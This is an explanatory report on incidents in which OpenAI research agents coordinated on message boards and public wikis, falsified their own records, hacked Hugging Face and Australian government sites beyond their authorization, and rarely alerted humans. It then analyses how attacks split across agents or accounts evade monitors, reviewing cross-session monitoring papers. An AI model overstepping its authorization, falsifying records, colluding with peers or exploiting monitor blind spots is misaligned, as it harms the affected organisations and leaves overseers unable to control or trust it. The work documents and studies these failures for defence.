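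The agents duplicated a lot of work. The coordinator wrote in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts". Even the main message board was a duplicate, because its founder didn't know that agents had opened another one about five hours earlier. At least two agents separately thought of a personal mailbox. Nobody ever posted in the first one, but other agents started to copy the second after several hours. At least three agents found ways to falsify parts of their own records before a fourth shared a ready-made version that many others adopted. The earlier discoveries may have gone unused because the agents that made them don't seem to have packaged them for anyone else.

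The board also had no way to prove who wrote a message. On July 13, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and the group had sent 429 signed messages. However, at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

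METR believes that the group reached some milestones that a single long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. The clearest examples are the experiments in which one agent risked its run and the surviving agents learned from the result. But the group found no general way past the imagined scorer in the period METR studied, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. There was also no comparison group of isolated agents with the same total budget, a gap that also weakens many of the published experiments on teams. In the attack on Hugging Face, a few agents made the decisive discoveries, and the board seems to have helped mainly by showing each discovery to hundreds of others within hours.

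### Why agents joined an attack they knew was out of scope

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. METR checked some transcripts to see whether agents had misunderstood their instructions. It found none that thought hacking Hugging Face was part of the task, and agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended. One noted that the user had authorized only the target server.

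Such doubts rarely changed what an agent did. METR describes one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using credentials it had no right to. A more typical agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

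Direct orders explain little of this. METR found that of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 66 mentioned a wider interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, 44 were exploring opportunistically, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labor, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. An agent could have several reasons. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them. JAN183411, for example, hoped that old records might contain something new, and noted that it had a large budget and could "help broader ecosystem".

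OpenAI attributes the behavior to training. It trains its models to split up work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool, and it believes this habit carried over to channels it had not provided. When it reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication rose sharply during the run. It also found cases in which training had rewarded agents for getting around a broken or impossible task by probing the systems around them. This explanation is plausible and fits the timing of the earlier messages in May, but it comes only from OpenAI. METR did not investigate how the behavior arose, although it notes that agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions.

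METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, none of which did so. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no obvious way to report and didn't look for one. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead.

### The limits of the investigation

OpenAI limited METR's review to the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost all the material dates from July 7 or later. METR therefore did not study the messages that agents exchanged in training in May or the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, any targets unconnected with the Hugging Face attack, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

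OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR's private version had more than 100 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30, so METR paraphrased many of the others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions except in the places it marks. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It acknowledges that, while drafting the report and negotiating the redactions, it kept in mind that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its findings.

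The transcripts OpenAI first provided covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. After METR pointed this out, OpenAI supplied more, and METR estimates that the fuller set covers slightly more than 90% of what agents did on the main board. Agents also communicated elsewhere, though apparently much less. About 7% of the transcripts contain entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but it cannot rule out better-hidden ones.

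The biggest weakness of METR's analysis is that AI did most of the reading. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR gave the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR found no sign that the agents had lied but is not confident it would have noticed. It also warns that they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about and may have made the teamwork look more impressive than it was.

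That warning applies most to the accounts of recruiters, lanes and leaders. The counts of about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files are more reliable because they come mainly from text searches. The estimates that 700 agents joined the attack and that one coordinator sent 10% of assignments depend on an AI model's judgment of each agent's activity and each message's purpose.

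### The German wiki

Other OpenAI agents had by then used a public website in much the same way. On September 4, 2026, four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Cormac Slade Byrd, reported that agents had turned DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers, into a message board. Willison (2026) summarizes their timeline in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents made their first test edits on May 11, a day before the first request for help on OpenAI's internal service. A moderator removed some of their posts in early June. From June 16, agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, and when they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they began making backup copies that would be deleted last. The activity stopped on June 22 but briefly resumed in early July.

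The agents were answering difficult research questions and were allowed to read the web but not post on it. Their tasks apparently had a time limit, and they left answers for one another on a public wiki to save time. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that they gave themselves 3,700 different names, though one agent may have used several. The posts also included ideas for attacking the wiki and impersonating its moderators. Fortune (2026) compares this exchange of tips on cheating with the one that preceded the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents on the wiki were mostly pooling answers, and the available accounts describe no coordinators, recruiters or lanes like those in that attack.

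OpenAI acknowledged the episode after Reuters reported it, and according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026), called it a misalignment incident. Reuters also reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks and that some people at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. A spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged an investigation, but Willison points out that this denial is quite narrow.

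The evidence for a larger pattern is weaker. A second Fortune report (2026), on September 9, described traces of agents on 12 more websites. The researchers believe these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, because they had permission to use the web and didn't need to escape a sealed environment. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that a group of volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds are a handful of posts. Volunteers can read what an agent wrote but usually can't tell which company was running it, and at that point OpenAI had confirmed only the German wiki case.

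### The Australian government sites

The Australian case was a more serious breach, but much less is public about how the agents worked. On September 23, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website in June. The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* identifies it as a Department of Health site. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files, and that this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The intrusion happened a month before the attack on Taiwan's government systems but became public after it.

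OpenAI apologized on September 29 and admitted that it should have informed the government sooner and worked with it more closely (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). Australian officials learned of the breaches almost three months after they happened. The agents had entered a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, but did not access individual medical records, and Albanese said there was no broader compromise of the government's network.

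The Australian government refers to a single agent, while Smalley and Greig describe several agents and more than one website. Neither account explains whether the agents communicated or divided the work. *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* (Moon, 2026) presents the breach together with other incidents that outside researchers had uncovered. This grouping doesn't establish that another group of cooperating agents was responsible, because one agent working alone could also have broken into a poorly protected portal.

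## Whether splitting a task defeats a monitor that sees one agent

Many of the checks that AI companies run on their models cover one request or one conversation at a time. An attack shared among many agents might therefore pass every check, although anyone who saw the whole of it would recognize a crime. The argument has four premises:

1. The monitor judges only what one context contains.
2. Each part of the attack also occurs in innocent work.
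3. No part carries a trace of the purpose.
4. Whatever joins the parts is out of the monitor's sight.

Therefore no single check reveals the attack.

On the Marlow job, one instance might survey the company's public servers while another looks into a flaw in the booking software and a third copies a database. Technicians routinely do all of these things. They amount to theft only as parts of a larger plan, which a monitor that sees only one instance can't see.

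The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but they must be true of every part of the attack, because one conspicuous step is enough to raise the alarm. More parts also mean more chances of an alarm. If a monitor has a 20% chance of noticing each part, and the chances are independent, it has a 79% chance of noticing at least one part out of seven. The same arithmetic applies to legitimate work, so an oversensitive monitor will interrupt most long, legitimate jobs.

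### How much one context contains

The first premise is true of a single-context monitor by definition, but a context can be anything from one message to a very long conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measured how much the size of the context matters. The study used 582 harmful tasks that an earlier dataset had each divided into 3 to 13 innocuous-looking requests, and a language model simulated the agent and its tools. The monitors gave each step a suspicion score from 1 to 10, with the alarm threshold set so that at most 10% of innocent conversations triggered it.

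| What the monitor read and judged | Harmful tasks caught | First alarm at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| One message from the agent | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, for its overall intent | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Extracts that another model picked from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

The "right time" runs from when the agent first commits to something harmful until it carries out the overall goal. An alarm after that is too late, because nobody can take back stolen data. Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The 17% figure is partly an artifact, because that monitor tended to flag the user's request just before the agent acted on it.

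Even the monitor that read a single message caught more than three quarters of the tasks, so most of them contained at least one step that looked suspicious by itself. Reading the whole conversation caught most of the rest. Splitting a task into separate messages therefore does little to hide it from a monitor that can read them all.

The effect of splitting a task among instances is harder to judge from these results. One agent received all the requests in each conversation, so its messages could reflect earlier content that a fresh instance would not have seen. But a monitor that reads a sub-agent's complete run has more evidence than one message provides. The tasks were also simulated and were not specifically cyberattacks, and Pramod and colleagues caution that good scores are no evidence of how the monitors would perform against a deliberate adversary. A 10% false-positive rate would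 also be too high for a provider with many users.

### Steps a provider can refuse

The second premise is a stronger claim than it seems. Pramod and colleagues define a split attack as one whose parts achieve the goal only in combination. Under this definition, a part can still be harmful by itself. In one of their examples, the agent sends a phishing email to get people's passwords, then logs in and emails the stolen data to the attacker. The phishing email alone doesn't steal the data, but a company can still refuse to let its model send the email.

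The GTG-1002 tasks that looked legitimate on their own included checking stolen passwords and extracting data. Whether such a request passes as innocent depends partly on how much the provider allows. Anthropic has since become much stricter, and its newer models run alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. For Claude Fable 5, one of its 2026 models, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, which match the stages of the Marlow attack quite closely.

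| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 | Stage at Marlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware, moving stolen data out of its owner's control | Block | Exfiltration |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, gaining access, moving between machines | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users | Exploitation and movement |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction | Reconnaissance |
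| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, analyzing logs | Allow | None |

Three of the four stages fall into categories that Anthropic means to block, whichever instance makes the request. But the classifiers have to recognize the step, and a single request to copy a database to a cloud service may not show whether the copy is a backup or exfiltration of stolen data.

OpenAI also tightened its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools, such a model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorized activity.

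Much of the published evidence for such safeguards comes from the attack on Hugging Face, which happened with them switched off. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. METR did not investigate this, but thought it likely that the cyber classifiers would have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and scaffold. These results concern agents that were trying to cheat on a test, so they are weaker evidence of how well the safeguards would work against a human attacker who presents every step as routine.

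### The cost to legitimate testers

Anthropic blocks some harmless requests on purpose. Its "safety margin" lets a request through only if it looks very clearly safe, and the margin is larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Tech Jack Solutions reports Anthropic's early figure that the classifiers sent fewer than 5% of sessions, on average, to an older model. That average includes people who never do security work, so it is a poor estimate for a penetration tester whose whole job falls into a blocked category.

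METR's investigators had a similar problem. OpenAI's cyber classifiers at first hindered them when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the Hugging Face attack. METR then received access without the classifiers, and calls that access crucial to its work.

Monitors also flag conversations in which the agent refuses to do harm. Pramod and colleagues built versions of their conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the models they tried, monitors meant to judge the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these conversations. A provider using such a monitor would send users to human review for requests its model had already declined.

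Laboratories try to reduce these drawbacks by checking who their users are. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, revised on October 6, 2026, relaxes the safeguards on several Claude models in three tiers. The lowest tier covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, and individuals can apply. The second covers authorized penetration tests, is open only to organizations, and allows up to 75 users. The third covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, and the US government takes part in the review. Every tier still forbids some uses, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks.

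Verification gives Anthropic information that it can't get from an agent's commands. For example, a company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. But even after Anthropic approves a customer, its classifiers can't tell from a command whether that customer has Marlow's permission. Anthropic therefore normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

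The burden falls most on small firms and independent researchers. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof must show that it has been registered as a business for at least a year, has two testers with offensive security certificates, and has done recent work. Testing for clients needs a separate approval. Anthropic aims to decide on the lowest tier in two days and the second in two weeks, but high demand has slowed decisions on the second. It also warns that approved users may still find legitimate work blocked.

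OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, also aims to reduce friction for defenders. OpenAI still prohibits data exfiltration, malware and unauthorized testing by approved users. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's program to the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify a person's identity before opening an account. A bank also has to monitor how the customer uses the account, and an AI company has to do the same with its users.

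### What a sub-agent has to know

The third premise requires sub-agents to work without knowing what the work is for, which can make them less effective. Lost context was a common cause of failure in the tests that led to VulnBot, and the main coordinator among OpenAI's agents began by asking its predecessor for full notes. An attacker who tells each agent very little should expect more repeated work and more missed findings.

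However, the context an agent needs doesn't have to include the purpose of its work. To move through Marlow's network, an agent must know which machines are there and which passwords work, but not whether Marlow agreed to the test. GTG-1002's operators pretended to work for security firms, so a Claude sub-agent could learn a lot about its target and still have no evidence of a crime.

The fourth premise depends on where the plan is. If the orchestrator is an instance of a model that the provider monitors, the plan is in that instance's context, and a monitor that reads one agent at a time can find it. If the orchestrator is an ordinary program on the attacker's computer, the provider receives only the separate tasks. It is unclear which arrangement GTG-1002 used, but Anthropic reports that Claude's notes recorded the stolen credentials, the extracted data and the progress of the whole attack.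 An instance that read those files before resuming work would have had a record of much of the operation in its context.

Even a monitor that saw the full plan might not have recognized an attack, because only authorization separates an intrusion from a penetration test. No context contained reliable evidence of whether the victim had agreed, so combining the contexts would not have supplied it. The false story about authorized testing may therefore have helped the attackers more than the division of labor did. The story becomes less believable once someone sees that the same group is "testing" about 30 organizations, including government agencies in several countries. But Claude kept a separate context for each campaign, so a monitor that saw only one context would have missed that too.

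### Hidden purpose and unread purpose

Monitoring can miss the purpose of an attack either because nothing in the agent's context reveals it or because no monitor checks the context that does. The first reason mostly applies to GTG-1002's sub-agents, and the second mostly applies to the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of the agents in that attack wrote in their reasoning that their actions were out of scope. OpenAI describes one that was going to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, noting that its instructions covered only its assigned target. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one went ahead. A person reading only the first agent's record, and none from the other 700 agents, would have learned what it intended to do and that it knew it lacked permission.

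METR found that the agents worked hard to falsify the records of their commands but didn't seem interested in altering their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full record could have read that too. One agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository under a title that made it look like routine diagnostics, which might have fooled a monitor that saw only the title.

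A chain-of-thought monitor reads a model's reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why this reasoning can reveal intent. Training rewards a model for its final answer and mostly doesn't shape the reasoning directly, so the reasoning may contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

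OpenAI already had monitors of this kind but didn't run them on the ExploitGym evaluations. It estimates that the system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that the attack was visible to anyone reading the agents' reasoning. The estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from its investigation to improve its monitoring for this kind of behavior. OpenAI also didn't say how many harmless runs the system would have flagged.

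Reading an agent's reasoning doesn't help a monitor that accepts the agent's point of view. When METR had an AI model summarize the episode of the disguised code change, the summary didn't make clear that the change was malicious. Another AI agent that reviewed the episode for METR suggested that the first might have made the behavior sound too worrying, since other agents on the message board had approved it. The reasoning may also become less informative as models change. OpenAI saw lower scores with GPT-6 Astra on its standard evaluations of how well monitors can use a model's reasoning.

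This method works less well when the purpose of the task is hidden from the sub-agent. A sub-agent that believes it is doing an authorized test will reason like an honest tester, so the reasoning that the monitor reads will appear to confirm the false story.

### Adding up weak evidence

Some steps in an attack give it away and some reveal nothing, but many are only somewhat more common in attacks than in innocent work. A monitor can't act on one of these alone, but several together may justify a closer look. Such evidence can add up quickly, as an invented example shows.

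Suppose one in 10,000 operations on a provider's system is an attack, where an operation is all the sessions that belong to one job. Each session contains a piece of evidence that is three times as likely in an attack as in innocent work. The odds of an attack start at 1 to 9,999, and by Bayes' rule each session multiplies them by three. After *n* sessions the odds are 3^*n* to 9,999.

| Sessions combined | Odds of an attack | Probability of an attack |
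|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 3 to 9,999 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 81 to 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 6,561 to 9,999 | 40% |

A monitor that evaluates each session separately never assigns more than a 0.03% probability that a session is hostile, however many it processes. If it stopped every session at that level, it would stop more than 3,000 innocent ones for each hostile one. A 40% probability is good reason for a human to investigate, but an automatic ban would be rash because about three in five such cases would be innocent.

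A threefold difference is plausible for some kinds of activity. Guru and colleagues studied banned accounts and found that several techniques, such as extracting stored passwords from a computer, were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole sample. More ordinary techniques, such as targeted deceptive emails, were about equally common among the highest- and lowest-risk accounts. However, everyone in the sample was already misusing Claude, so the study can't show how often innocent users do the same things.

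If the second and third premises were completely true, each part would be equally common in innocent work and in attacks. The multiplier would then be one, and eight sessions would provide no more evidence than one. The monitor would have to look for evidence in the connections between sessions, such as the fact that all eight concern Marlow.

The 40% figure also assumes that in innocent work, one suspicious session doesn't make the next more likely. Penetration testers violate this assumption because the same innocent explanation accounts for all their suspicious sessions. Suppose that ten of the 10,000 operations are authorized tests, and that they produce the suspicious evidence as often as attacks do. After eight sessions, the probability of an attack is only about 8%, and further sessions can't raise it above one in 11. If the provider could identify and exclude those ten testers, the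 figure would return to about 40%, which is another reason to verify them.

The sessions must also belong to the same operation. If the provider doesn't link them, its suspicion of each one stays at 0.03%. If it mistakenly links sessions from eight unrelated customers, its suspicion that they are part of one operation can rise to 40% even though no such operation exists.

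## Monitors that combine evidence across sessions and accounts

A provider that wants to combine weak evidence must first decide which sessions to compare. It can't have a language model read each new request alongside everything other users have written, because that would be far too expensive and the model would overlook the relevant parts. Researchers have proposed two main solutions. One is to group similar activity regardless of who it comes from, and the other is to keep a running list of what each user has obtained.

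### Grouping similar activity from different accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that handles each request in up to four steps.

1. An ordinary single-context monitor reads the request and the conversation behind it, and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar content.
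3. The system compares the embedding with the average of each existing group of conversations. It adds the conversation to the closest group, or starts a new group if none is close enough. Each group keeps a store of its most suspicious entries, without duplicates.
4. In rare cases, a second language model reads the request together with the group's most suspicious entries, then allows or refuses the request.

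The fourth step happens if the request looks quite suspicious but not enough to refuse outright, or if several earlier entries in the group have moderate scores that together pass a threshold. If one account surveyed Marlow's servers and another studied its booking software, their conversations would probably share names and technical details, and might end up in the same group, where the second model could see both.

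Grouping also keeps the monitor fast. For example, if a million earlier conversations were sorted into 5,000 groups, each request would need 5,000 comparisons instead of a million. Brown and colleagues found that about 99% of requests took hardly longer than with the ordinary monitor alone. The remaining 1% had to wait for the second model.

The attacks in the test were capture-the-flag cyber challenges that AI agents worked on, with the work divided among separate contexts. To simulate traffic, the researchers mixed the resulting conversations with recordings of coding agents and web assistants doing innocent work. The innocent conversations outnumbered the harmful ones by 10 to 1 or 100 to 1. The single-context baseline used the same small OpenAI model and the same safety instructions. An attack counted as caught once the monitor refused any of its requests.

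At a ratio of 10 to 1, the baseline caught 75% of attacks and wrongly interrupted 2.72% of innocent conversations. The combined monitor caught between 81% and 87% at similar false-positive rates. At 100 to 1, with a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the combined monitor caught 65.8% and the baseline caught 55%. Combining evidence raised the catch rate by roughly 6 to 12 percentage points. The paper's most quoted finding is that a standard monitor catches divided attacks only a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. That finding comes from a separate test without the surrounding traffic, and it makes single-context monitoring look weaker than it was in these tests.

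In the slowest cases, the combined monitor also reduced the number of harmful steps before detection from 37.2 to 25.4. But the researchers counted every step of a missed attack as a step before detection, so a monitor that misses fewer attacks automatically looks faster. The faster setting also interrupted 4.3% of innocent conversations, which is too many for a large provider.

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, fully aware of how it worked. They found that related work could end up in different groups, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous entries stayed in a group and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems. They also found that the monitor caught ordinary attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, because people who try this tend to reuse variants of the same text across accounts. Brown and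 colleagues write that their monitor helps against divided attacks but does not solve the problem, that a determined attacker can still hide evidence, and that the advantage shrinks as innocent traffic grows.

### Recording what a user has obtained

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, start from the user account and ignore most of what the user says. They argue that intent is a poor basis for detection because it appears mainly in the prompt, where users can describe their purpose however they like. The model's outputs are harder to disguise. GTG-1002's operators, for example, could call their work a security test, but that didn't change what Claude produced for them.

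Before Magnet can run, experts must list the components that each kind of attack requires. For phishing, the list might include a form that captures passwords, a deceptive email and instructions for hosting the page. After each session, a language model reads only the AI's side of the conversation and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). Magnet then merges the results from all the user's sessions with a logical OR, so a component counts as obtained if it appeared in any of them. If three sessions give (1,0,0), (0,0,0) and (0,1,0), the user's inventory is (1,1,0), or two of the three components. Magnet flags the user when the inventory covers a chosen share of any attack's list.

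A long run of harmless sessions doesn't dilute the evidence because a component can only be added once. An investigator can also understand the reason for the alert by seeing which components the user has and which are missing.

The test's 336 scenarios covered two harms, phishing kits and improvised incendiary devices, and none involved breaking into a network. The innocent material mixed real ChatGPT conversations with failed attempts at the attacks. Isak and Dressman call the set balanced, and their percentages fit an even split of 168 attacks and 168 innocent histories. The case counts below assume that split.

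| Detector | Attacks caught (of 168) | Innocent histories flagged (of 168) |
|---|---|---|
| Each session judged separately | 75 (44.6%) | 3 (1.8%) |
| One judgment on the 20 most suspicious messages | 121 (72.0%) | 7 (4.2%) |
| Magnet | 126 (75.0%) | 6 (3.6%) |

Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions at all. Magnet's inventory added only five attacks to what a much simpler method caught. Magnet was steadier when the researchers filled histories with repeated material. At the highest level of repetition, it caught 66% of attacks and the simpler method caught 43%, but at some lower levels the simpler method did as well or better.

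Magnet processes the AI's output once per session, which the researchers describe as moderate overhead. They don't report how long it takes to raise a flag. Because Magnet evaluates whole sessions, it would be less suited than Brown and colleagues' monitor to stopping an attack in progress.

Isak and Dressman acknowledge that Magnet can detect only attacks that experts have already broken down into components. It also follows a single user ID, on the assumption that the attacker doesn't spread the work over several accounts. If it were applied to intrusions, it would also be difficult to tell a penetration tester from a criminal, since both obtain the same components. The researchers address this by keeping intent and trust as separate signals that each organization can weigh for itself, but neither signal shows whether Marlow agreed to a test.

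### Innocent traffic that resembles an attack

How well these monitors perform depends heavily on the innocent activity in the test. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, separated routine work from work that only looks like part of an attack. The small test set had 26 attacks and 14 cases of each kind of innocent work. The attacks were scripted misuse of business agents, such as an assistant that handles customer data. Three detectors ran on the same Claude model. The results below come from a version of the test in which individual sessions revealed less.

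| What the model read | Attacks caught (of 26) | Routine work flagged (of 14) | Look-alike work flagged (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Every message from every session | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| The 50 most significant fragments | 19 | 0 | 3 |

A model that read all the sessions together caught no more attacks than one that read each session separately, even though all the text fit easily into its context. Selecting the evidence mattered more than having all of it, as one would expect if models recall less accurately from long contexts. Azarafrooz, of the security company Intrinsec AI, warns that the test is too small to rank specific models. With only 14 look-alike cases, one more mistake changes the false-positive rate by seven percentage points.

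Another detector, *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses no account information. It compares the embedding of each request with those of all earlier requests, using a model trained to place fragments of the same harmful goal close together. A second model identifies near-repeats of earlier requests and gives them the same verdict as before, which keeps common harmless questions from triggering alarms. TwinGate interrupted more than 76% of harmful goals and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of innocent requests. In one test, an attacker got between one and two answers on average before the first block.

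This false-positive rate is much lower than the others, but it applies to single requests, and an AI agent can make hundreds of them in a job. At 0.2% per request, an innocent agent that made 500 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block, if the errors were independent. The test also used general harmful questions instead of requests from cyber agents. TwinGate is fast, handling more than 1,700 requests per second on four graphics processors, but one processor's memory holds only about 6 million past requests, or 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests per second. Sun and colleagues found that merging similar entries let the system work almost as well with a quarter of the storage.

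Bowen Sun, who led the work on TwinGate, also led a study that is much less favorable to it. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested several defenses on 91 synthetic cyber tasks, including adapted versions of TwinGate and Brown and colleagues' monitor. The innocent traffic included 11,393 requests for exactly the same pieces of work that the attacks needed. Each defense could refuse at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. In the main test, the best defense within these limits still let 97.6% of attacks succeed, and the adapted versions of TwinGate and Brown and colleagues' monitor stopped none.

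Better models would not remove the difficulty. Suppose three accounts each ask for one harmless piece of code. They might belong to a single attacker who collects all three answers, or to three strangers who each use their own. If the provider sees identical traffic in both cases, a monitor that relies on this traffic cannot tell them apart. Sun and colleagues prove this formally and conclude that a provider needs something beyond the traffic, such as reliable links between accounts, a cost for opening new ones, or control over how users combine the answers.

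A provider can stop attacks while refusing fewer innocent requests if innocent users return under accounts it recognizes. In the study's most favorable case, an ideal monitor could stop every first attempt while refusing about 0.8% of the matching innocent requests, compared with 17.5% if innocent users always appeared under new accounts. This advantage disappeared when attackers could try again after a refusal.

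These results are compatible with Brown and colleagues' more encouraging ones, because the innocent traffic differed. In Brown and colleagues' simulation, most innocent conversations were about something else, whereas Sun and Zhao's team gave innocent users the same goals as the attacker. Real traffic lies somewhere in between, and nobody outside the AI companies can measure where. The sessions of an intrusion may also be easier to link than those of a synthetic coding task, because every session that works on Marlow's network contains Marlow's addresses. Pramod and colleagues complain that tests of misuse monitors are scattered and hard to compare, and the detectors here differ even in whether they count requests, conversations or users.

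### Why most alerts would be wrong

Malicious accounts are rare, as malicious sessions are, so even a monitor far more accurate than these would produce mostly false alarms. If 100 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts are malicious, a monitor that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones would produce 80 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 7% of its alerts would be correct.

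Results on the same population would be much worse at the published false-positive rates. The comparison is rough because Brown and colleagues measured false positives per conversation instead of per account, and an account with many conversations has more chances to be flagged.

| Monitor | Malicious accounts flagged (of 100) | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
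| Invented example: 80% caught, 0.1% wrongly flagged | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Brown and colleagues, at 100 to 1: 65.8% and 1.47% | 66 | 14,700 | 0.4% |
| Isak and Dressman: 75% and 3.6% | 75 | 36,000 | 0.2% |

Human reviewers can work with a 7% success rate. If an investigator needs half an hour per alert, 1,080 alerts take 540 hours, or a week's work for about 14 people, and the provider finds 80 attackers it would otherwise have missed. At the rates in the table's second row, the same job would take about 185 people. The monitors in these papers would need either a much stricter threshold, which would miss more attacks, or another stage of automatic checking before human review.

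An automatic ban is much harder to justify because it would shut out 12 or 13 innocent customers, many of them penetration testers, for every attacker. The monitor would have to flag fewer than one innocent account in 12,000 for half of the bans to be correct.

A provider can instead apply a second, more careful check to the flagged accounts. If that check keeps 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones, 72 attackers and 50 innocent users remain, and 59% of the alerts are correct. But 28 attackers now escape instead of 20. The calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If both mistake the same penetration testers for criminals, the second check will remove far fewer false alarms.

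Human review is also slow compared with the attacks. The credential thieves whom Google investigated needed less than six hours. If a provider waits for an investigator, it may identify the attacker only after the data is gone. As a compromise, the provider could reasonably match its response to the strength of the evidence. An unreviewed alert could justify refusing one risky request, as Brown and colleagues' monitor does, or pausing a session until the customer confirms it. The provider should close an account only after a person has reviewed the evidence. Wrongly refusing a request still harms an innocent user, but much less than closing their account.

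### The privacy cost of comparing users

To find an attack spread over many accounts, a provider has to keep conversations and compare those of unconnected users, almost all of whom are innocent. In Brown and colleagues' design, the second model may read excerpts from several customers' conversations before deciding about one of them, so a person's request can come under review partly because of what strangers wrote.

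On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for organizations that had previously paid for no retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* argues that this is necessary because espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only across many requests. Anthropic staff could read a conversation only if the system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers used software that prevented copying, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. Anthropic automatically deleted the data after 30 days, with exceptions for investigations and legal duties.

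Many customers didn't find this sufficient. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that companies such as Microsoft restricted their employees' use of the models, and that Anthropic reversed the policy in less than three months. For a law firm or a bank, the objection is partly that rules about privileged or non-public information limit who may see it, even if the reviewer is careful.

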